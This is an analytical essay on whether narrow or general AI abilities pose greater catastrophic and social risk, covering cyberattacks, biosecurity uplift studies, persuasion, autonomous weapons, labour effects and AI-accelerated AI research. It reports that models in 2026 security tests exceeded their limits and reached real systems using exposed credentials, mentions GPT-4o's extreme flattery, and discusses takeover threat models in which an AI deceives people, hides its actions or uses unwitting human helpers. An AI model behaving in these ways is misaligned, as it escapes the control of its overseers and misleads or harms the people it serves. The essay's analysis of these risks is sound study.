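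Attackers may not have needed new flaws anyway. The NCSC reports that even groups linked to governments often get in through vulnerabilities that already have a patch. AI can help with such attacks by doing the routine work on more targets at once, as it did in the 2025 espionage campaign. RAND also saw one AI model continue a break-in that a different model had started, which saved time and money. If an organisation cleans up only part of a break-in, the next one could therefore be easier, and investigators may find it harder to work out who was responsible.

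AI developers have caused some break-ins. In the summer of 2026, security tests of models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta went beyond their intended limits, and the models reached real systems. Martin reports that most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials.

There are signs that attacks are becoming more common. In *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, Jones (2026) reports a warning from Palo Alto Networks that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload. The company sells security services, so it has an interest in the warning, but people who respond to break-ins may notice an increase before it appears in official statistics. Spies try to stay hidden, and a victim may not discover for months that someone has copied its files.

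So far, much of the burden has fallen on defenders, who have spent time checking reports and installing updates. Worse harm may still come. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the following months. The agency also considers it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure, locking files or systems and demanding payment.

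### Who gains, the attacker or the defender?

Schneier thinks Anthropic had commercial reasons to advertise the danger, and he suspects that it withheld the model partly because it couldn't afford to run it for everyone. But he also calls the underlying truth "scary", because many models are becoming good at finding and exploiting flaws. He expects more danger in the short run, since exploiting a flaw seems easier than fixing it. In the long run he expects defenders to gain more, because developers will use AI to find and remove flaws as a normal part of writing software.

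The NCSC expects defenders to keep the structural advantage, according to its annual report. This is compatible with Chismon's statement for the NCSC in September that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Defenders own their systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. But owning a system helps only if someone has the time and money to maintain it, and the NCSC says in the report that defenders will need investment and clear direction to benefit.

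Software with enough maintainers is likely to become safer. Horne noted that large companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of Linux's core, which runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. Browsers and phones install many of their updates automatically. As Schneier points out about Firefox, attackers can never again use a flaw that has been fixed. If maintainers remove flaws faster than new code adds them, attackers will have fewer left to find. But a better model may find flaws that earlier models missed, so even a thoroughly checked program needs checking again.

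AI can also find mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for such mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. It found and fixed an error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A British government pilot, Project DROMOS, found hundreds of potential problems in live government systems.

For ordinary companies, the greatest danger is the time between the release of a patch and its installation. If a company takes L days to install a patch and attackers take A days to build a working exploit from it, the company is exposed for

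W = L − A

days, or not at all if it installs the patch first. A company that takes 30 days is exposed for 10 if attackers need 20. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 29 days, although it has become no slower. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Installing patches that quickly leaves less time to check them, so companies will have to accept more of the accidental breakdowns that Chismon describes.

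Old and unmaintained systems are most at risk. Many connected devices, such as cameras, routers and industrial controllers, rarely receive updates, and some cannot be updated. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports widespread flaws in such devices and connects them with weaknesses in critical infrastructure. When the maker of a device has stopped supporting it, a newly discovered flaw may last as long as the device. The owner can isolate it from the internet or replace it, but both cost money, and Horne says organisations have kept outdated systems running for years to save on upgrades.

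Schneier expects a similar problem outside computing. A tax code is also a set of rules with exploitable flaws, and he is confident that investment banks are already using AI to search for loopholes. A software company can release a patch within days, but a legislature may take years to close a loophole, and the people who profit from it lobby to keep it open.

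## Which catastrophic harms need only one superhuman ability?

A large cyberattack comes closest to needing only one superhuman ability, because most of its steps can be done on a computer. A biological attack also requires laboratory skill and materials. A lasting loss of human control over AI would probably require broad ability, though several narrower systems might supply it together. For most harms, whether one superhuman ability is enough depends on what the people involved can already do.

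Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model with powerful biological abilities could help a malicious expert develop a new weapon, and that damaging cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. Many people dismiss the risks of AI, according to the essay, because they associate catastrophe with AGI, which seems distant. The essay says that only loss of control depends on AGI.

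The comparison to a toddler with a loaded gun fits a system that can carry out a whole attack once someone starts it. It fits a model that designs a virus less well, because someone still has to make the virus. An assessment of each harm should cover what else the attack requires, whether people can supply it, and what physical work remains.

| Harm | What AI could supply | What else it takes | Is one ability enough? |
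|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Finding flaws and breaking in | A target and, for lasting damage, knowledge of the equipment | Often |
| Biological attack | Designs and advice | Laboratory work, materials and release | Perhaps, for a skilled team |
| Mass persuasion | Convincing conversation | A large audience and a harmful aim | To persuade, yes; to cause a catastrophe, unclear |
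| Autonomous weapons | Recognizing targets and steering | Factories, explosives and orders | Yes, for an army that has the rest |
| Lasting loss of control | Planning, deception and control of machines | Possibly human helpers | Probably not |

### How several steps change the odds

Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the attack is then the five separate chances multiplied together:

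P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 3% |
| 100% at one step, 50% at the other four | 6% |
| 90% at every step | 59% |
| 1% at one step, 90% at the other four | 0.7% |
| 100% at one step, 90% at the other four | 66% |

If an attack takes five steps and an unskilled attacker has a 50% chance of success at each, a specialist system that performs one step perfectly only doubles the overall chance of success. A general-purpose model that raises the chance at every step to 90% increases the overall chance almost twentyfold, so it would help such an attacker more.

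One superhuman ability is enough when a skilled team already has the other abilities it needs. If the team is good at four of five steps but has only a 1% chance of completing the fifth, a machine that solves the fifth raises the team's overall chance of success about a hundredfold.

*Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, assumes that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. When an attack takes many steps, the likely culprit is still a powerful actor, such as a state. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source, so an AI system that removes steps could change who is most dangerous.

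If an attacker can try each step up to three times, the chance of completing each step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 51%. But retrying helps only if the attacker can tell that a step has failed, has the resources for another attempt and hasn't alerted anyone. Another attempt may take minutes on a computer, but in a laboratory it may take a week and use up materials.

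### Cyberattack on infrastructure

Catastrophic harms generally need more than one superhuman ability. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because almost all their steps lie within one field and are easy to repeat. General-purpose models have already completed entire simulated break-ins, although no defenders were watching. Morris and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper on jaggedness that an unexpected jump in the ability of automated systems to find security flaws could endanger power grids or banks before their defences can be improved.

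Work in a single field can require several skills, however. Hacking into a large network takes reasoning, coding and knowledge of the systems inside it. A single general-purpose model can have all of these, but a program that only spots flaws in code would leave most of the attack to people.

Breaking into a utility's computers is easier than causing a catastrophe. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. A national disaster would have to last longer or hit many operators at once. AI could help attackers hit many operators by repeating the same work against each one, but whether the damage lasts depends more on the equipment and on how well its owners can repair it.

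### What biological design models can do

Biology is a better test of the claim, because some of its most capable AI systems are narrow in the strict sense. These models learn from protein or DNA sequences, much as a language model learns from text. Some predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation, and others design new proteins or whole genomes. The DNA model Evo 2 trained on about nine trillion base pairs from all domains of life, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

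The same biological predictions can help people develop medicines or weapons. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools for dangerous capabilities. The assessment put 13 in its "Red" category of high concern, some because they could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were "Amber", which means they need case-by-case follow-up. The ratings concern what a tool might contribute to an attack, so a high rating doesn't mean that someone with the tool could carry out the rest of the attack.

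A recent paper, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, reports the first working virus genomes designed by AI. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect only bacteria. The researchers, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, made nearly 300 of the designs and obtained 16 viable viruses, according to CAS, a scientific information service. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus they based their designs on. This could be valuable as antibiotics lose their effect.

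About 95% of the designs failed, even though an expert team had chosen and built them. Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, called the work an important milestone but noted that these genomes are relatively small. As genomes get longer, CAS expects the number of designs that scientists must build and test to rise much faster than the amount of computing needed. *From prompts to genomes* explains that a realistic-looking sequence may not work because a virus also has to copy itself, package its genome and suit its host. Laboratory work may therefore be the main obstacle even if design models improve.

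Smithsonian reports that the researchers also excluded certain genomes from Evo's training data to stop it from designing viruses that infect humans, animals, plants or fungi.

Dangerous designs can also come from tools meant for medicine. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes a drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were only designs on a computer, and someone would still have had to make the molecules. The magazine also reports that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

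Specialist models are hard for outsiders to use, which has offered some protection, but general-purpose models may weaken it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, considers the risks when AI agents operate these tools for their users. Such an agent would supply some of the other abilities that a specialist model lacks, but it would not do the physical work.

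### What novices achieved in the laboratory

General-purpose models are already better than most experts at answering biology questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Novices using the models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, as GPT-4 did without doctors in the diagnosis trial.

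Laboratory work has been different. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study, using harmless bacteria, of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The groups were too small to show a reliable difference, and experts helped anyone who got stuck. An earlier version of ChatGPT had repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

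In the largest trial so far, novices who could use AI were about as likely to finish a series of safe tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus as those who had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

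Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further on average, however, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

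One explanation is that people learn laboratory work by doing it and can't learn it from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, based on the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one task, which involved joining pieces of DNA.

| Stage reached | People |
|---|---|
| Began the trial in the AI group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
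| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 chose wrongly at a step that needed no manual skill, and the models had often given incorrect advice. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded in the laboratory. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, better advice could have roughly doubled the number of successes, though most people would still have failed.

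Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might show a larger benefit. The 2025 results are a poor guide to how much current models can help a novice.

Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much a lack of experience prevents misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports them. More than half of the group without AI learned to keep cells growing, a basic skill, but very few completed the whole sequence. A determined person could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks or find a teacher.

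An attacker also needs materials, which AI advice can't replace. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) covers a RAND plan that includes disrupting access to weapon materials as well as controlling information. Disrupting access could stop even an attacker with a perfect design.

These trials leave out trained scientists, for whom one new ability might matter most because they may already have a laboratory and need help with only a single problem. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic considered dangerous. Even for a trained team, success is far from certain. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed.

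### Persuasion and autonomous weapons

Persuasion needs no laboratory or factory. A popular chatbot already has an audience of millions, so a more persuasive model could affect many people as soon as its developer releases it. The publication *Transformer* suggests that the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, may have played a role in several suicides. In *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that, in experiments with almost 77,000 people, the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

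It is less clear how persuasion alone would cause a catastrophe. Talking people into a war or a coup would also take good timing, knowledge of local politics and a way to overcome rival messages. A government or political movement could provide these, and would then need only the persuasive model. Without such help, the model could still do serious harm to individuals or slowly damage public debate.

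Autonomous weapons need even less intelligence if an army supplies everything else. They have to move, recognize a target and attack it, and a specialist system can do each of these. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which rival states program millions of drones to retaliate when someone crosses a border. One violation triggers a response, which crosses another border, and the fighting spreads before leaders can stop it.

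No machine in that exchange needs superhuman judgement. As in the Flash Crash, simple rules could be dangerous because the programs react to each other so quickly. But the story begins after machines with human-like dexterity have taken over much of mining and manufacturing, which requires much broader AI. With today's factories, a state would need years and many workers to build such a force. A smaller conflict could still escalate in the same way.

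Critch and Tsimerman classify disasters by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. If people intend to kill, the AI system they use needs no goals of its own, and they can make up for many of its weaknesses. An AI system that acted against everyone's wishes would have to do without that help or get it by deception.

### Is an uneven system safer?

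Morris and colleagues give an argument on each side. One is that a system brilliant in one field may lack the common sense to use its ability safely, and so might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend, who in some versions follows orders too literally. A program that excels at cutting a power company's costs, for example, might switch off a backup supply because nobody had told it that a hospital depended on it.

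A very uneven system, however, depends on people to do what it can't. It may need their help to carry out a long plan across several fields, which gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong. Morris and colleagues think this may make it less likely to escape human control than a system with even abilities. They call for more research on how unevenness relates to real harm.

The two arguments are compatible because a narrow system's poor common sense makes accidents more likely, while its dependence on people makes a takeover less likely. That dependence does not protect against misuse, since the people who supply the abilities the system lacks may be the ones who want to do harm.

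Morris and colleagues also argue that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on a single narrow skill, so a rising capability floor is an important warning sign. They expect that without some memory and planning ability, even a model with great strengths is unlikely to have much effect. This is convincing for a model that acts alone, but a skilled team could find a specialist biological model useful even though it has almost no general abilities.

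### Does loss of control require broad ability?

People can briefly lose control of an AI system that has no advanced abilities. The models that reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026 used basic methods. A lasting loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, would be much harder to bring about. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) links this danger to generalist systems that can act and pursue goals on their own.

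Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined the most extreme outcome in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
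- the ability to keep operating without people to support it

The team thinks a system that lacked any one of these would fail. For example, a superhuman hacker might gain control of machines but still be unable to repair a power station.

Human resistance is another reason to think that an AI system would need broad abilities to take control. People who realize they are losing control can cut off electricity, isolate networks or refuse to cooperate, and they need only one approach that works. KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level but lost to an amateur who exploited a single weakness. A system that opposed humanity would face far more varied attacks, so it would need to be at least adequate in every area where people could exploit a weakness.

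The Existential Risk Observatory objects that Vermeer's analysis focuses on the wrong stage. Many historical genocides needed only simple technology once the killers were in control, and an AI system in power would not need to act quickly. This is a good reason not to be reassured by the difficulty of causing extinction, but it assumes that the system has already gained control, which is the part that seems to require broad ability.

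A better reply is that one system doesn't need to have all the abilities. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe a "patchwork AGI", in which many agents with complementary skills together reach general ability. In their example, several agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes the summary.

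A patchwork could form gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinator. Testing each agent separately might not reveal it, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems beyond any single member. *Institutional AI* (2026), which builds on their work, lists collusion and coordination failures among the dangers, and notes that it may be hard to tell who is accountable when many agents each contribute a little.

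The patchwork idea weakens the claim that loss of control requires one AGI, but broad abilities are still needed, because somebody or something has to choose the goal, divide up the work and notice when a part has gone wrong. Most of the agents in the financial example are also closer to general-purpose models with different tools than to narrow systems such as chess engines.

Each handover between agents also adds a step that can fail, so a long plan needs agents that can detect and repair their mistakes. Agents built on the same model may miss the same mistakes, so adding more of them wouldn't necessarily help.

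People could fill some of the remaining gaps. Tomašev and colleagues consider a group of AI agents that sets its own objectives and hires human experts for narrow tasks or physical work. This weakens the argument that dependence on people makes AI systems safer, because each person might see only a harmless part of the plan. For instance, a technician who installs a server may have no way of knowing what it is for.

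## Do systems that excel in one field matter more to society than general ones?

A system with one exceptional ability can change society well before AGI arrives, but general ability will probably have the larger effect in the end. A system that excels at one task leaves the rest of the work to people, and their speed limits how fast the whole job gets done. AI research may be an exception, because progress there could improve AI in every other field.

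People who seem to disagree about this are often answering different questions:

- Which comes first, a large effect from one exceptional ability or a large effect from AGI?
- Which has more effect per system?
- Which has more effect in the end?

Someone could, without contradiction, expect a hacking model to cause the first big shock, a typical chatbot to affect more people than a typical specialist system, and AGI to matter more than any of them.

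### Which comes first?

In April 2026, the journalist Harry McCracken wrote in Fast Company's *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI proves that obsessing over AGI is folly* that AI might beat people at some jobs and never match them at others, and that this would be no reason to take it less seriously. Anthropic had just reported that Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who relied on a phone or the power grid had reason to care about that, however far away AGI was.

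McCracken is right, almost by definition, that AI will surpass people in single fields first, since a system can't surpass them in nearly every field without surpassing them in at least one. Many such abilities will have little effect outside their own field, as with Stockfish's strength at chess, but one ability in a field as important as computer security is enough to cause trouble.

However, Mythos Preview is poor evidence that specialist systems come first. In *Mythos is Just the New Normal*, Miessler (2026) points out that it is "not even a cyber model", but one designed to solve problems well, and he expects similar jumps at least twice a year. He and McCracken can both be right, because the skill that alarmed people was a single one, but it came from the model's general training.

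Toner argues more broadly that people who extrapolate AI's progress to AGI are too quick to skip to the end. She uses an example from her training in chemical engineering. If hot fluid rises from one plate in a box while cold fluid sinks from another, the whole box eventually reaches the same temperature, but before then the fluid swirls, and hot and cold patches last for a long time. She would rather ask in what order AI abilities arrive, how long the gaps between them are, and how heavily people can use each one. Some abilities might be easy to scale up 100,000-fold while others remain difficult.

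Software security shows why the order in which AI gains abilities can matter. AI made flaws easy to find before it made them easy to fix, and maintainers now have a backlog of flaws that attackers could exploit. If fixing had become easy first, maintainers could have dealt with each new flaw as it appeared. Either order ends with AI that can do both, but the first is much more dangerous along the way. Toner concludes that people who want AI to help defend against hackers or disease should work on those uses now, instead of waiting for better models to make them easy.

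Her argument depends on how long the gaps are between AI becoming good at one thing and at the next. If AI became good at everything a few months after it became good at hacking, the order would have little time to matter. If the gap were ten years, the early abilities could determine which companies and governments had the most influence over the later ones.

### Which has more effect per system?

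A general-purpose model has wider reach than a narrow one because it can serve a law firm, a school and a software company on the day of its release. It also takes less work to adapt. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Each step up reduces the effort needed to make a computer do something new. Building a translation program once took a specialist team, for example, but is fairly easy with a language model.

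A widely used system can still have a small effect on each user. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Morris and colleagues doubt that exceptional abilities matter much when a model's capability floor is very low, by which they mean the "Emerging" level of their grid. They think exceptional abilities on top of a higher floor could transform society long before AGI, and suggest that a "Competent" floor might be enough with the right combination of strengths.

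Improving a model's weakest abilities makes each exceptional ability more useful, because the model can do more of the steps that the exceptional ability doesn't cover. This applies mainly to systems that work without much help. AlphaFold has no general abilities, yet scientists use it routinely because they do the rest of the work themselves. Its effect depends on how much work that is.

### How one fast step affects the whole process

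A formula from computing makes this precise. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. His argument, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any process with steps that follow one another. If one step takes a share f of the total time, and it becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes S times faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

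| Share of time the step takes | Whole process if the step is 100 times faster | Whole process if the step takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 9.2 times faster | 10 times faster |

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a specialist system makes a 30-day step 100 times faster. That step now takes about seven hours, but the other 70 days of work remain, so the project still takes just over 70 days. A general-purpose model that made every step only 1.5 times faster would finish the project in about 67 days.

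If the step took 90 of the 100 days, the specialist system would cut the project to 11 days. The general-purpose model would have to make every step about nine times faster to match that. A specialist system therefore has its greatest effect where one task takes nearly all the time, as calculating moves does in chess.

Once a narrow system speeds up one step of a process, nearly all the remaining time goes to the steps that people still do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) predicts that such tasks will become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too. Success in one field can therefore create demand for AI with other abilities.

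### AlphaFold and drug development

AlphaFold sped up one step in biological research: working out a protein's structure. Experiments can take months or years to do this, while AlphaFold can often predict a structure in minutes. By 2022 its public database held predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times the number that scientists had determined by experiment.

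The measured effects on research are large, but much smaller than a thousandfold. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Clinical articles were also twice as likely to cite research linked to it. Researchers chose whether to use AlphaFold, so some of the difference may come from existing differences between those who did and those who didn't.

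Drug development has many steps that a protein structure can't shorten. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage takes for a typical new drug.

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Finding a compound that acts on the target | 1.0 |
| Developing it into a promising lead | 1.5 |
| Improving the lead | 2.0 |
| Tests before human trials | 1.0 |
| Three phases of human trials | 6.5 |
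| Approval and launch | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

Knowing a protein's structure helps mainly with the first three stages of drug development, which take 4.5 years, or a third of the total. If AI made all the work in those stages 100 times faster, the whole process would still take about nine years, making it only about 1.5 times faster. AlphaFold does just one part of that work. If determining structures took six months of the 4.5 years, eliminating that time would make development about 4% faster.

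However, Amdahl's law covers only time, and most drugs fail. On the same team's figures, only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The biggest obstacle is the second phase, which only 34% pass. An AI system that chose better targets could raise that to 50% without making any stage faster. About 17% of drugs would then succeed, yielding almost 50% more drugs from the same number of trials. A narrow ability can therefore have a large effect if it improves the step at which most projects fail.

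### Effects on jobs

Morris and colleagues suggest that systems with uneven abilities tend to help workers, while those with even abilities tend to replace them. If a system is excellent at some parts of a job and bad at others, an employer still needs someone for the parts it does badly, and that person can now get more done. A system that is about equally good at every part may have little effect as long as it costs more than a worker, but once it costs less, many employers could switch to it at about the same time.

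Morris and colleagues don't test this hypothesis with employment data. Radiology is consistent with it so far, since radiologists still have plenty of work even though software can read certain scans. But in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators and copywriters among the few occupations with substantial job losses, although language models' abilities were very uneven at the time.

This is probably because clients paid those workers mostly to produce text, so the models' weaknesses in other fields didn't protect them. By contrast, the sociologist Karen Levy, quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that truckers do more than drive. They also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, deal with customers and do paperwork, and she expects these tasks to be much harder to automate than highway driving. For any worker, the important question is how much of their job the system can do, which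 may have little to do with how uneven its abilities are overall.

Even a system that only helps workers can reduce employment. If translators can check machine translations twice as fast as they could translate the text themselves, an agency needs half as many translators unless its customers order more. Radiologists have avoided such job losses because demand for scans has grown quickly.

Research and writing jobs involve many different tasks, which may be why models still struggle to take over whole jobs. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

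Some people expect AI systems that can replace any remote worker without changes to the workplace. Toner doubts that these "drop-in remote workers" will appear before AI has transformed much else. In the meantime, she expects organisations that can change how they work to gain most, especially new ones with fewer old habits. People and AI may keep working together for a long time, because people can cover for AI's weaknesses.

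### Which has more effect in the end?

The strongest case for general ability is that it could eventually make most mental work cheap. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call this prospect "Cognitive Industrialization". They estimate that better hardware and more efficient programs together cut the cost of running a given AI task at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost

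$1 billion / 4⁶ ≈ $244,000

after six years, and just under $1,000 after ten. Tasks that only the richest companies can now afford would then be open to almost anyone, even if AI's best abilities never improved. The effects would reach jobs, education, science and politics together, while a specialist system changes mainly its own field.

The estimate assumes that recent trends will last for years, and Genewein and colleagues list reasons why these trends might help less than expected. More advanced models may need far more computing power, and in contests such as cyber defence both sides would have to keep paying for the newest models. But even if costs only halved each year, which is half the estimate's rate on a logarithmic scale, the same task would cost about $1 million after ten years.

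Narayanan and Kapoor don't think cheap and capable AI will change the economy that quickly. They call AI a "normal technology", but they put electricity and the internet in the same category, so they still allow for an enormous effect. They argue that AI methods can improve suddenly, but products that use them take longer to develop, and adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work.

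A new technology may do most of its good after people replace the old process. The benefits of electricity were hard to find in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Amdahl's law does not account for such gains because it assumes that the steps of a process stay the same.

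Adoption is slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One problem was that its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed that the doctor suspected an infection. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to collect real driving experience safely, whereas AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

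On this view, whether institutions are ready to use a system matters more than whether it is narrow or general. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes another essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor call it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone. McCracken also thinks people pay too much attention to AGI, but for almost the opposite reason. He worries that AI will cause serious problems before AGI arrives, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to come long after the abilities that make them possible.

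The argument from adoption is convincing for benefits that depend on many people changing their habits, but weaker for harms that a few people can cause. A hospital has to train staff, test a system and satisfy regulators before AI improves its care, but a criminal with a capable model can attack the hospital's computers right away. Armies can also adopt AI quickly, as the US military did with Maven. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

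They also predicted that AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world fields. They argued that in many fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that trained people are already close to that limit. Their examples were forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. The advances in mathematics and hacking in 2026 suggest that AI can pull far ahead in more fields than they expected. But neither field depends much on chance, so their predictions about forecasting and persuasion could still be right.

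General systems will probably affect society more than specialist ones in the long run, because they can take on each new bottleneck in turn, including the work that specialist systems always leave to others. Experts mainly disagree about whether this will take years or decades, which depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development.

### When the one field is AI research

An AI system that excels at AI research could help build better systems for biology, law and further AI research, whereas a better chess engine improves only chess. Morris and colleagues note that engineering is a major bottleneck in machine-learning research. A model that excelled at coding could therefore speed up the field even if it produced few original ideas.

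The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public measurement of how fast Anthropic is improving its models uses the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a best estimate of 1.9 times the previous pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams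 Building AI* (2026). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure Bot Mutiny describes as a guess.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR has some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It also doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

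Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find ways to use that power better. Suppose each source provides half the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate. Research then has to advance three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.
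2. Research itself needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the pace of research is proportional to √(L × C), where L is labour and C is computing power. If C stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling progress at first takes four to nine times as much research labour. Faster work also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she suggests that it may now take about ten times as much. She compares this to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers who must coordinate with one another. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain.

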